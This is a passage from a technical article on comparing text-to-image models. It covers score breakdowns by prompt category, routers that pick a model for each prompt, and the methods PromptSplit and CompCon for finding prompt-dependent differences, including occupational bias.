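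Some of this disagreement came from prompts that are hard to judge. A rater who doesn't know what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like can't tell whether an image shows one, and people may differ on whether a sculpture is "futuristic". Wiles and colleagues therefore selected prompts on which raters agreed across all the models and the three methods that rate images individually. On the 725 skill prompts that remained, all four methods gave the same results. Selecting prompts this way makes the comparison more stable, but it drops prompts that people may want to use.

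The study also gives a reason to be careful with the car and dog example, because CLIP-Score sometimes ranked the worse model first. Wiles and colleagues treated the order given by most rating methods as correct for each pair of models. The other automatic metrics never reversed that order, although some missed a significant difference or found one where the human ratings had none. The comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α is worth repeating with a stronger metric before concluding that people would see the same reversal.

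Hall and colleagues found similar instability when they ranked four generations of Stable Diffusion on several datasets. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and variety by coverage, which indicates how much of that range the generated images represent. The quality rankings were similar across datasets, but the variety rankings were not. Stable Diffusion 3 was among the most varied models on GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects photographed around the world, and the least varied on COCO and ImageNet. It also had the worst FID on every dataset despite the best precision. A breakdown by category can therefore lead to different conclusions about quality and variety.

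They also divided the GeoDE results by region. Quality improved more for Southeast Asia and Europe than for West Asia and Africa. For Africa, Stable Diffusion 3 had lower coverage than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the newer model's images were less varied.

### Two leaders with different errors

Scores can also be broken down by kind of error instead of kind of prompt. In the test by Abdoli and colleagues on 48 demanding image descriptions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Their scores on single prompts often differed much more. Gemini got full marks for the car-shaped mailbox that FLUX.2 got wrong. For a swimming competition with starting blocks numbered 5 to 8, FLUX.2 scored 85.5 and Gemini 43.8, because Gemini garbled the numbers and drew extra swimmers.

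Both models most often miscounted objects, garbled text and distorted shapes. But Gemini more often added things that weren't in the prompt, with nine cases in 48 images, and FLUX.2 more often broke the laws of physics, with seven. These counts are too small to establish a stable difference, since a count of nine in 48 has a standard error of nearly three. The model that judged the images also belongs to the same family as Gemini 3 Pro Image. The errors suggest further tests, such as generating several images for each prompt in a new set about reflections and shadows.

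### What a single choice costs

Suppose that someone could send each prompt to whichever model does better on its category. Compared with using the better single model for everything, the average score would rise by

gain = ½ · (average size of the gap − size of the average gap),

where size means the gap without its sign, and both averages weight each category by its share of prompts. If one model leads on every category, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero. If the models tie overall, the second term is zero and the gain is half the average size of the gap. An exact tie is therefore the case in which choosing by category helps most, for any given sizes of gap.

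On an even mix of car and dog prompts, always using PixArt-α gives a score of 36.46. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5 for cars and PixArt-α for dogs gives 36.67, a gain of 0.21 points. This gain is half the difference between the average size of the gap regardless of which model leads, 0.645, and the average gap in PixArt-α's favour, 0.225. The gain rises to 0.28 at the mix where the models tie. On even mixes of the other two pairs, it is 0.52 for trains and baseball bats and 0.80 for elephants and fire hydrants. For the two programming tasks, the gain is 2.9 percentage points on an even mix and 4.9 at the mix where the models tie.

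### How a router learns which model to use

A program that chooses a model for each prompt is called a router. Hu and colleagues designed one, PAK-UCB, that learns while people use it. It treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose between several slot machines and gets some information before each pull. Here the information is the prompt, and each machine is a model. For every new prompt, the algorithm goes through these steps:

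1. It turns the prompt into a CLIP embedding.
2. For each model, it predicts a score from the prompts that the model has already handled, using a kernel to give more weight to similar ones.
3. It adds a bonus to the prediction, which is large if the model has handled few similar prompts.
4. It uses the model with the highest sum, scores the new image and adds the result to that model's record.

The bonus makes the algorithm try models it has little information about. Without it, one poor image early on could stop the algorithm from ever using a model again. PAK-UCB keeps a separate record for each model, so it can learn that Stable Diffusion 1.5 does better on cars and PixArt-α on dogs. A method that fitted a single set of weights for all models did worse in the experiments.

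Hu and colleagues measure how much score is lost while the algorithm learns. For each prompt, they subtract the expected score of the chosen model from that of the best model for that prompt. The regret is the sum of these differences over all prompts so far. They prove that for a variant of the algorithm, the regret after T prompts with G models grows at most in proportion to √(GT), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per prompt shrinks roughly as 1/√T. In their experiments with real models, PAK-UCB achieved a higher average CLIP-Score than always using the best single model. It also adapted when they added a new model after 2,500 prompts.

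The router by Zhao and colleagues needs no training because it reuses the benchmark results. It identifies which capabilities a request involves, looks up how well each model did on them and picks the model with the best expected result. A second version picks the cheapest model whose expected result is close to the best.

They tested both versions on prompts whose results the router had not seen:

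| Choice of model | Average score in both languages | Computing time per megapixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random model for each prompt | 83.85 | 19.2 GPU-seconds |
| Always ERNIE-Image, the best single model | 89.51 | 28.2 GPU-seconds |
| Router, best expected quality | 89.85 | 46.5 GPU-seconds |
| Router, lowest cost at similar quality | 89.51 | 22.2 GPU-seconds |

The first version scored 0.34 points higher than ERNIE-Image but needed 65% more computation, and the lower end of the interval for that gain was close to zero. The second version matched ERNIE-Image's score with 21% less computation, but a loss of more than 0.2 points, the limit the researchers had set in advance, remained possible.

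*Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (2025) reports a similarly modest gain in quality. The best fixed model scored 7.01 for visual appeal, and the router scored 7.11. The router tended to choose one model for landscapes and another for cartoons and paintings. For pictures of people and other general subjects, it mostly kept the large FLUX model but halved the number of sampling steps.

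Some reported gains from routing may not be real. If two identical models each generate one image per prompt and the router is credited with the higher score, the router appears to win. With a standard deviation of 2 points between images for the same prompt, the apparent gain would average about 1.1 points, several times the gain in the car and dog example. A fair test must choose the model on one set of images and score it on another. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) did this on GenEval, a test of objects and their properties. Choosing a model for each prompt raised one score from 0.937 to 0.946 when the same images were used for choosing and scoring, but the advantage disappeared with new random seeds.

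### Small gains on average, larger gaps for particular users

These results suggest that not everyone should pick models prompt by prompt. The gains from doing so are small, partly because many reversals occur between models that neither a router nor a well-informed user would choose. Combining GLM-Image's score for written text with LongCat-Image's scores in the other four groups would give a total of 85.8, still below seven of the other models in the benchmark. For a broad mix of requests, the best all-round model is usually a good choice.

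But the gain from routing is an average over everyone's prompts, and few people's prompts resemble the average. Someone who makes only posters and picks LongCat-Image because it ties with GLM-Image loses 9.6 points on the capability that matters most to them. A company that translates code and chooses its language model by a test made up mostly of completion tasks could lose 33 points. When two tied models are the only candidates, perhaps because of their price or licence, the choice should depend on the gap between them on the intended kind of prompt. The average gain from routing matters mainly to someone who runs a service for many different users.

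The gains are also limited to what the score measures, so a router that maximises CLIP-Score ignores variety. *DAK-UCB* (2026) therefore extends PAK-UCB to account for the variety of outputs when choosing a model.

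## Finding the prompts on which two models disagree with PromptSplit

A breakdown by category finds only the differences that someone thought to test. Few people would have scored "corporate" and "beautiful" portraits of surgeons separately, yet the gap between FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image was far larger on the "beautiful" ones. Comparing the models on each prompt separately would avoid the need for categories, but it requires many images per prompt. With 50 images for each of 30,000 captions, the two models would have to generate three million images in total.

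Lotfian and colleagues introduced PromptSplit in February 2026. It searches for disagreement modes, which are groups of similar prompt-output pairs that occur much more often with one model than with the other. Users don't have to name the groups in advance. PromptSplit can work with one output per prompt from each model because it combines evidence from similar prompts.

### Subtracting one model's images from another's

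PromptSplit builds on KEN (Kernel-based Entropic Novelty), which ignores the prompts. *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, Li and Farnia, 2024) introduced KEN to find kinds of images that are more common in one set than in another.

Suppose a list of features φ(x) describes each image x. Multiplying every pair of features, including each feature with itself, gives a square table, φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. The average of these tables over a model's images is the model's covariance matrix C. (Unlike in FID, one doesn't subtract the mean first.) The simplest features are one-hot, which means that the list has a 1 for the kind of image that x is and a 0 for every other kind. C then has each kind's share of the images on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

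Subtracting one model's matrix from the other's gives the gaps between their shares of each kind of image. An eigenvector of this difference matrix is a direction in the feature space that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. With one-hot features, each kind of image has its own eigenvector, and the eigenvalue is the gap for that kind. Real embeddings are not one-hot, but Zhang and colleagues proved that the largest eigenvalues still approximate the gaps if the images form tight, widely separated groups.

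In the doctor and nurse example, where model A always follows the stereotype and model B always reverses it, suppose the features encode sex alone, with (1, 0) for a man and (0, 1) for a woman. Half of each model's images show men, so both covariance matrices have ½ and ½ on the diagonal, and their difference is zero. KEN would find nothing. (The FID of 4 between these models, worked out earlier, depended on an embedding that also showed the job.)

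### Adding the prompt

PromptSplit describes each output together with its prompt. If φ_T(t) is the list of features for the prompt and φ_X(x) is the list for the output, their tensor product φ_T(t) ⊗ φ_X(x) contains every entry of the first list multiplied by every entry of the second. With one-hot features for the job in the prompt and the sex in the image, this gives one entry for each of the four combinations. The diagonals of the joint covariance matrices are:

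| Prompt and output | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, man | ½ | 0 | +½ |
| Doctor, woman | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Nurse, man | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Nurse, woman | ½ | 0 | +½ |

The difference now has the eigenvalues +½ and −½, each twice. The positive eigenvalues correspond to male doctors and female nurses, which only model A generates, and the negative ones to female doctors and male nurses, which only model B generates.

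To compute a kernel from the features of two items, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For the joint features this gives the product kernel:

k( (t, x), (t′, x′) ) = k_T(t, t′) · k_X(x, x′)

Two pairs are similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are similar. A male doctor and a male nurse have an output similarity of 1 in the example, but their prompts have a similarity of 0, so the product is 0.

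PromptSplit compares the two models through the difference operator

Λ = C_{T⊗X} − η · C_{T⊗Y},

where C_{T⊗X} is the joint covariance matrix of the first model, C_{T⊗Y} is that of the second, and η is a weight. The whole procedure is:

1. Give both models the same prompts and collect their outputs.
2. Turn every prompt and every output into an embedding.
3. Combine each prompt with its output by the tensor product.
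4. Average over the pairs to get each model's joint covariance matrix.
5. Subtract η times the second model's matrix from the first model's.
6. Find the largest positive eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.
7. For each eigenvector, list the prompts and outputs whose joint features lie most nearly along it.

Swapping the two models finds what the second one produces more often. The last step gives a list of prompts with pictures from both models, and a person still has to work out how they differ. CompCon, introduced in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025), instead searches for a verbal description of the difference.

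### The hospital portraits again

The same calculation works on the hospital portraits that Vandewiele and colleagues sorted by hand, if their labels serve as one-hot features. HiDream-I1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew almost the same share of men over all five jobs. By sex alone, the largest eigenvalue of the difference between them is 0.008. With the job in the prompt included, four combinations have positive eigenvalues:

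| What HiDream draws more often | HiDream | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women as hospital directors | 57% | 15% | 0.084 |
| Men as paramedics | 93% | 67% | 0.052 |
| Men as surgeons | 100% | 92% | 0.016 |
| Men as cardiologists | 96% | 92% | 0.008 |

Each eigenvalue is the gap within a job multiplied by one fifth, that job's share of the prompts. The largest eigenvalue is more than ten times the value from the comparison by sex alone, and it also identifies the job where the gap occurs.

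With weight η, a combination gets a positive eigenvalue when the first model produces it more than η times as often as the second. With η = 1, any excess is enough. With η = 2, only the female directors would qualify here, with an eigenvalue of 0.054.

### Working with similarities instead of features

With real embeddings, the joint covariance matrix is too large to compute. If the prompt and the output each have an embedding of 512 numbers, as in a common version of CLIP, their tensor product has 262,144 entries, and the matrix has as many rows and columns. Lotfian and colleagues also use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which corresponds to infinitely many features. The bandwidth σ sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar.

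They get round this with a matrix of similarities between samples, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as Λ. For n pairs from each model it has 2n rows and columns, in four blocks:

| | First model's pairs | Second model's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First model's pairs | K_T ∘ K_XX | K_T ∘ K_XY |
| Second model's pairs | −η · K_T ∘ K_YX | −η · K_T ∘ K_YY |

K_T contains the similarities between prompts, and the other K matrices contain the similarities between outputs of the models named in their subscripts. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and everything is divided by n.

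FID loses a lot by keeping only a mean and a covariance, and PromptSplit would too if its features were the embeddings themselves. But a Gaussian kernel has so many features that, with η = 1 and unlimited data, Λ is zero only if the two models have the same joint distribution of prompt and output embeddings. Lotfian and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their method isn't meant to capture every aspect of how a model behaves. Some detail is certainly lost with a finite sample and the approximation described next.

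### The random projection and its cost

The time needed to find the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix grows with the cube of the number of samples. PromptSplit's faster version summarises each pair of prompt and output in r numbers. For a Gaussian kernel, one draws random vectors ω_t and ω_x and computes

cos(ω_t·t + ω_x·x) and sin(ω_t·t + ω_x·x),

where t and x are now the embeddings. One repeats this r/2 times. Multiplying the numbers for two pairs and averaging over the draws gives approximately the product kernel, because cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b = cos(a − b). The covariance matrices then have only r rows and columns, whatever the number of samples, and the work grows in proportion to nr² + r³.

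FINC (Fourier-based Identification of Novel Clusters) had already sped up KEN with random features of this kind. In *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024) ran FINC on sets of 250,000 images in 74 seconds on a graphics processor, whereas KEN ran out of memory above 10,000. On images that GigaGAN, a text-to-image model, had generated from COCO captions, FINC's results suggested that the model was weak on zebras, giraffes and trains. Like KEN, FINC doesn't use prompts, so these results can't show what GigaGAN generated when a caption mentioned a zebra.

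These are PromptSplit's running times in seconds on COCO captions:

| Samples | Exact method | r = 1,000 | r = 2,000 | r = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 43.7 | 88.2 |
| 5,000 | 112 | 5.4 | 40.3 | 163 |
| 10,000 | 903 | 7.8 | 64.2 | 158 |
| 30,000 | – | 17.8 | 72.3 | 207 |

With 10,000 samples, the exact method took 903 seconds and the projection with r = 1,000 took 8 seconds. With 1,000 samples, the exact method is faster, so there is no reason to approximate.

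Part of the 903 seconds may also be avoidable. KEN's similarity matrix has the same form as PromptSplit's, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, rewriting KEN's matrix as a symmetric one cut its time for 10,000 samples from 456 seconds to 17. PromptSplit's matrix can be rewritten the same way, but the time would still grow cubically, so large sets would still need the projection.

### How accurate the projection is

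The abstract of the February paper puts the projection's error at order 1/r². Theorem 1 in the same paper proves something much weaker. If λ is the list of exact eigenvalues and λ̃ the list of approximate ones, the theorem states that

‖λ − λ̃‖ ≤ √( (8 + 8η²) / r ) · ( 1 + √(2 log(1/δ)) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. This error is of order 1/√r. Halving it takes four times as many dimensions, whereas an error of order 1/r² would need only about 1.4 times as many. The abstract that Lotfian and colleagues published for the ICML 2026 conference no longer mentions 1/r² and promises only a "controlled approximation".

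The bound is also loose. With η = 1, r = 3,000 and δ = 5%, it is 0.25, almost four times the largest eigenvalue in the occupation experiment below. Reducing it to 0.01 would require about 1.9 million dimensions.

The proof has a gap. Its last step uses the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, which bounds the change in a symmetric matrix's eigenvalues by the change in its entries, with both changes measured as a root sum of squares. The proof describes the similarity matrix as symmetric, but the printed matrix isn't, because it has a plus sign in one off-diagonal block and a minus sign in the other.

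An example with one pair from each model shows why this matters. If the similarity between the two pairs is a and η = 1, the matrix has rows (1, a) and (−a, −1) and eigenvalues ±√(1 − a²). Lowering a from 1 to 0.99 moves the eigenvalues from 0 to ±0.14. The inequality would allow a total change of at most 0.014, but the actual change is 0.20.

This invalidates the step in the proof, but the theorem may still be true, since the errors of a random projection aren't arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues had pointed out the same obstacle for KEN's matrix in the FINC paper. Their proof avoids it and gives an error of order 1/r^¼, so halving the bound requires sixteen times as many dimensions. A similar argument would presumably work for PromptSplit.

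Lotfian and colleagues tested projection sizes r from 800 to 5,000 by comparing two text-to-image models on 30,000 captions. With 800 dimensions, they recovered the main disagreement modes, but the smaller ones were noisy. The ranking settled between 1,500 and 2,000, and the top modes at 3,000 were almost identical to those at 5,000. These results support their default of 3,000 better than the theorem does, at least for the largest modes. The 8-second run in the table therefore used fewer dimensions than they would recommend.

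### Tests with planted differences

Lotfian and colleagues tested whether PromptSplit finds known differences, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and a coloured version of them. Twenty prompts covered each digit from 0 to 9 in colour and in grey, with 1,000 images per prompt. They planted ten differences by pairing the prompts for coloured digits from 5 to 9 with grey images in the first set, and the prompts for grey digits from 0 to 4 with coloured images in the second. The top ten disagreement modes matched exactly these ten prompts.

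A method without prompts could have done nearly as well on this test, because the pooled images differ too. Grey fives make up 10% of the first set and 5% of the second, and grey zeros make up 5% of the first and none of the second. With one-hot features, the pooled images alone would therefore give ten positive eigenvalues of 0.05, the same as the joint comparison. The joint comparison also shows that the extra grey fives came from requests for coloured ones. A harder test would swap images between prompts so that the pooled sets were identical, as in the doctor and nurse example.

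The other planted tests have the same limitation, though PromptSplit passed them all:

- Cityscapes came as oil paintings and forests as pop art in one set, while the other set had photorealistic versions. Mountains were photorealistic in both. Two eigenvalues stood out, one for cityscapes and one for forests.
- The language model DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, with different constraints on its answers about film genres and historical events. A third topic served as a control. Again there were two large eigenvalues, and the top answers showed horror films in place of action films and the Peloponnesian War in place of the fall of Rome.
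- Artificial embeddings came from eight clusters per model. When k clusters differed, there were k large positive eigenvalues and k large negative ones. When none differed, all the eigenvalues were close to zero.

### Occupations and everyday captions

Lotfian and colleagues compared two real image models, PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion XL, on portraits of nine occupations. They generated 500 images, though it is unclear from the paper whether that is the number per occupation. Nurses had the largest eigenvalue, about 0.065. Carpenters and teachers had the next largest among the examples shown, where the models' portraits differed in age or gender, and judges had the smallest, about 0.016.

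If the occupations have equal shares and the kernel treats their prompts as unrelated, no eigenvalue can exceed one ninth, or 0.111. The value for nurses is then 59% of this maximum, and the value for judges is 14%. But Lotfian and colleagues don't count the men and women in the portraits, so the size of the gender difference is unknown. Each eigenvalue also combines any gender difference with any differences in lighting, uniform or background.

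The larger experiment used the 30,000 captions of COCO's 2014 validation set with Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-Σ and Kandinsky. The leading modes between Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Σ concerned the geometry of tennis courts, the placement of plates and the composition of scenes with ramps. A benchmark is unlikely to include these as categories, which is the best argument for a method that doesn't need predefined categories. With 5,000 to 10,000 samples, the main modes were already visible but contained some stray prompts. They became stable at 30,000, and generating more images for the same captions, up to 90,000, changed little.

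Lotfian and colleagues also compared models with the COCO photographs, treating the photographs as a second model's output. Each photograph has a caption, so the comparison uses the pairing of captions and images, which FID ignores.

Lotfian and colleagues also used the same quantity to steer Stable Diffusion XL. At each step of image generation, they nudged the model in the direction that reduced the sum of the squared eigenvalues between its images and 100 reference paintings in a given style. The results looked more like the paintings, but the evidence consists of example images.

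### Questions about actors and presidents

PromptSplit also works on text, and the results for language models are easier to check because the answers are short. Lotfian and colleagues asked several models 20,000 factual questions from the NQ-Open collection. Two leading modes of disagreement between Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 were questions about actors and about American presidents. Qwen answered "Morgan Freeman" to four different questions about who played a role, including two about the teenage girls in the series *Saved by the Bell*, while Gemma named a different person each time.

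All eight of these answers are wrong, so an accuracy score would give both models zero on the four questions and hide that one of them had a stock answer. The example also shows that a large eigenvalue is evidence of a difference between the models, not evidence that the second is better. Someone has to look at the outputs to decide whether either model is at fault.

Sometimes the answers differ partly in format. When Lotfian and colleagues compared Llama 3.2's answers with the reference answers in NQ-Open, one leading mode was about the release dates of phones and tablets. Llama dated the iPhone 5 to September 2012, which was correct but less precise than the reference answer of September 21, 2012. In the same mode, Llama's date for the second iPad Pro was wrong by years.

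Small eigenvalues don't guarantee agreement either. In comparing Gemma 3 with Llama 3.2, Lotfian and colleagues show five questions from a mode they present as an example of similar answers. The models agreed on four, but on the other, about a soap opera role, Gemma named Michael Bolton and Llama answered that it wasn't sure.

In a further test, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 named a celebrity, an American city and a fast car, with 10,000 answers for each. Gemma nearly always gave one or two names, while Llama's answers were more varied. When models differ in variety, the eigenvalues depend on which model comes first. Suppose Gemma always names one celebrity, and Llama names that person 20% of the time and ten others 8% each. If a third of the prompts ask for celebrities, one-hot features give a single eigenvalue of 0.27 with Gemma first, but ten of 0.027 with Llama first. Someone who ran the comparison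 only with Llama first could easily dismiss the ten small modes as noise.

### Whether the scores had hidden these differences

Lotfian and colleagues motivate PromptSplit by arguing that FID, the Inception Score and CLIP-Score can hide prompt-dependent differences, but they report neither FID nor CLIP-Score for any of the pairs they compare. Their experiments show that the models differ on particular prompts, but not that the models had equal scores.

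In the comparison by Zhang and Wan described earlier, the CLIP-Scores on COCO captions showed a significant but tiny difference between Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Σ, the two models that disagreed about tennis courts and plates. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two studies used different sets of generated images and may have used different settings.

One could test this directly by computing FID and CLIP-Score on the same 30,000 images, checking whether the models tie, and then averaging the individual CLIP-Scores within each disagreement mode. If one model scored clearly higher on the tennis captions, the aggregate score would have hidden a difference that CLIP-Score can measure. If the two scored the same there, they would differ in content or in something CLIP's embeddings miss.

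### What the eigenvalues depend on

An eigenvalue reflects the embedding networks as well as the models. In the doctor and nurse example, suppose the kernel gives the two prompts a similarity of s and gives images of a man and a woman a similarity of c. The positive eigenvalues are then

½ · √(1 − s²) · √(1 − c²).

When s and c are both zero, this equals the ½ found above. If the image network gives images of men and women a similarity of 0.9, it falls to 0.22, and if the prompts also have a similarity of 0.9, it falls to 0.095. It reaches zero if either network gives its two items identical embeddings. A small eigenvalue can therefore mean either that the models agree or that the embeddings don't capture how the models differ.

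Lotfian and colleagues used DINOv2 for images and Sentence-BERT, a network that embeds sentences, for text. Repeating the analysis with other networks is sensible, since the results may change. When Zhang and colleagues ran FINC with two different image networks, the top two modes were the same but the third differed.

The kernel's bandwidth similarly affects which groups are found. FINC found groups of nearly identical images when the bandwidth was small and broader groups when it was large. If the bandwidth is much too small, every image is similar only to itself, so there are no groups to find. Groups can also merge when their eigenvalues are close, because any linear combination of two eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector. A single mode may then include prompts about two unrelated subjects.

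Prompt frequency also affects the ranking. A complete disagreement on one prompt in a thousand has an eigenvalue of at most about 0.001 if no other prompts resemble it, so it would rank below a mild disagreement on a common subject. PromptSplit doesn't require users to choose categories, but their choice of prompts still determines what it is likely to find. Someone who cares about a rare kind of prompt can add more examples of it for both models.

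The models must also receive the same mix of prompts. Suppose two identical models draw all doctors as men and all nurses as women, but the first receives 60% doctor prompts and 40% nurse prompts, while the second receives the reverse. Male doctors then have an eigenvalue of +0.2 and female nurses −0.2, even though the models respond to each prompt in the same way. A comparison of logs from two services with different users would have this problem.

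PromptSplit ranks disagreement modes but doesn't test whether they could have arisen by chance. Even two sets of images from a single model would give some positive eigenvalues. With one output per prompt from each model, a permutation test can supply a threshold. The test swaps the two outputs for each prompt with 50% probability, then recomputes the largest eigenvalue. If the models respond identically, the swaps make no systematic difference, so a few hundred repetitions show how large an eigenvalue chance alone produces. With 10,000 samples and r = 1,000, 200 repetitions would take about 26 minutes at the speed in the table. A mode that exceeds the threshold still needs checking on new prompts, as does a category picked for its large gap.

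## Describing hidden differences in words with vision-language models

With PromptSplit, users have to work out from the images how two models differ. CompCon (Comparing Concepts), which Dunlap presented at the 2025 ICCV conference, describes the difference in two short texts. One names a visual attribute that one model adds, such as "flames", and the other describes the kind of prompt that triggers it, such as prompts about strong emotions.

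### VisDiff, which ignores the prompts

CompCon grew out of VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. VisDiff takes two sets of images and looks for descriptions that fit the first set better than the second. A vision-language model captions 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 lists possible differences based on the captions. CLIP then scores how similar each candidate description is to every image, and VisDiff ranks the candidates by how well these scores separate the two sets.

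VisDiff compared the first two versions of Stable Diffusion and reported that version 2 used more vibrant colours and more often put a frame or border around the picture. Dunlap and colleagues checked the colour difference without CLIP by measuring saturation. Average saturation was 112.6 for version 2 and 110.5 for version 1 on the prompts used to find the difference, and 98.0 and 93.5 on a separate set of prompts.

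This is a difference between the models as a whole. VisDiff pools the images, so it has the same weakness as FID. In the doctor and nurse example, it would find no difference if the pictures were plain headshots.

### Proposing an attribute and checking it

For each of 50 prompts, CompCon makes a grid with three images from the first model in the top row and three from the second in the bottom row. GPT-4o, the vision-language model, then lists attributes that appear more often in the top row, each in five words or fewer.

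CLIP then tests every proposed attribute on all the starting prompts. If s₁ is the cosine similarity between the attribute and the first model's image, and s₂ is the same for the second model, the divergence score for a prompt is

z = 1 if s₁ > t and s₁ − s₂ > δ, and z = 0 otherwise.

The threshold t checks that the first model's image shows the attribute, and δ checks that the second model's image shows it clearly less. With several images per prompt, most of them must meet both conditions. Here is an invented example for "flames", with the thresholds that Dunlap used on test data, t = 0.2 and δ = 0.05:

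| Prompt | s₁ | s₂ | s₁ − s₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An enraged opera singer | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1 |
| A revolutionary speech | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1 |
| A campfire on a beach | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A calm lake at dawn | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |

Both models draw the campfire with flames, and neither draws flames on the lake. The attribute's score is the average of z, which is 0.5 here. The score depends heavily on the thresholds. Raising δ to 0.08 would lower it to 0.25, and lowering t to 0.15 would raise it to 0.75.

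Because z is never negative, differences in opposite directions can't cancel. If model A comes first in the doctor and nurse example, the attribute "a man" gets z = 1 for the doctor prompt and z = 0 for the nurse prompt, so the average is 0.5 even if the pooled headshots are identical. Finding model B's male nurses requires running the comparison again with model B first.

### Searching for the prompts that trigger it

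The second stage starts from one attribute and looks for a description of the prompts on which the models differ:

1. Sort the starting prompts into those with z = 1 and those with z = 0.
2. Show GPT-4o 25 prompts of each sort and ask which concepts the first sort shares and the second mostly lacks.
3. Have GPT-4o write 25 new prompts that fit this description without mentioning the attribute.
4. Generate images for the new prompts with both models and compute the share of prompts with z = 1.
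5. Add the new prompts to the two lists and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, CompCon keeps the description for which the largest share of new prompts shows the difference. In a comparison of PixArt-α with SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, one attribute was "wet streets". The first description vaguely mentioned art styles combined with emotional adjectives, and only 8% of the new prompts showed the difference. The last one described bleak and desolate urban scenes, and the share was 52%. The share also rose from 12% to 76% for "mandala circular designs" and from 8% to 44% for "decay".

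Each round uses 25 prompts, so 52% is 13 prompts, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The final shares are also probably somewhat too high because they were picked for being the largest.

Dunlap puts the cost of GPT-4o at about $0.50 for proposing attributes and $0.02 per attribute for each round. Testing ten attributes for five rounds each would cost about $1.50, not counting the computing time for the images, and would take around four hours at five minutes per round.

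### Sixty planted differences

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real models, so Dunlap built a test set called ID² (Input-Dependent Differences) with 60 planted differences. All the images come from one model, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. To plant neon colours in peaceful scenes, for example, GPT-4o wrote a prompt about a quiet lake at dawn and a second version with neon colours reflected in the water. The images from the altered prompts were treated as the output of a second model.

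Each planted difference has 50 such prompts, with three pairs of images per prompt. CompCon also gets pairs from 200 unrelated prompts, where the two images differ only in the random seed. The planted difference therefore affects a fifth of the 250 prompts.

GPT-4o compared each method's answers with the planted attribute and prompt description, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related answer and 0 otherwise. The top-5 column gives the highest score among a method's first five answers.

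| What the method had to find | Method | Top 1 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attribute | CompCon | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | VisDiff | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| | Word frequencies in captions | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| | Language model reading captions | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Kind of prompt | CompCon, five rounds | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| | CompCon, one round | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| | Word frequencies in prompts | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| | Language model reading captions | 0.03 | 0.28 |

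In one case, the planted attribute was Venetian blinds in small dining and drawing rooms. CompCon returned "striped window blinds", while VisDiff, which used only captions, returned "wooden floor".

CompCon's lead over VisDiff is less certain than it looks in the table. The gaps are 0.13 and 0.06, but with 60 cases, the standard error of a gap could be as large as 0.09 if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The improvement from one round to five is also within that range.

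Four doctoral students made 40 assessments of a sample of the test set. They judged the planted attribute to be visible in all 40 and the description to fit the prompts in 39. When they described the differences in their own words, they named the planted attribute 36 times and the kind of prompt 34 times. In a separate check of 25 answers, GPT-4o's grades agreed with people's grades almost as well as people's grades agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.635 against 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement).

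### Flames, wet streets and older men

Dunlap then applied CompCon to pairs of real models. The last column of this table separates style from bias and from failures to follow the prompt.

| Attribute | Model that adds it | Compared with | Kind of prompt | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames | PixArt-α | SDXL-Lightning | Strong emotions such as rage and grief | Style |
| Wet streets | PixArt-α | SDXL-Lightning | Desolate cities | Style |
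| Mandala designs | SDXL-Lightning | PixArt-α | Serene or cosmic themes | Style |
| Decay | PixArt-α | SDXL-Lightning | Well-kept things in abandoned places | Prompt following |
| Older men | PixArt-α | SDXL-Lightning | Traditional professions such as cooper | Bias |
| Women with glasses | SDXL-Lightning | PixArt-α | White-collar jobs | Bias |
| African American people | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Playground 2.5 | Media professions such as podcaster | Bias |

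A prompt about an enraged opera singer doesn't specify flames, so images with and without them can match it equally well. Another prompt specifies a flower garden around a run-down, abandoned petrol station, so an image of a tidy station doesn't match it. A question-based metric could have detected that error, but nothing in the opera singer prompt would lead to a question about flames.

The finding about media professions shows only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew African American people more often than Playground 2.5 did. Without counts for each model, we can't tell whether Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws too many or Playground 2.5 too few. Dunlap also doesn't report FID or CLIP-Score for these pairs, so the results, like PromptSplit's, don't show that a tied score had hidden the differences.

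In a comparison of four models, PixArt-α and Playground 2.5 both associated strong emotions with flames, although they have different architectures. Dunlap suspects their training data is the cause, since the developers of both models selected highly aesthetic images.

### Newer models

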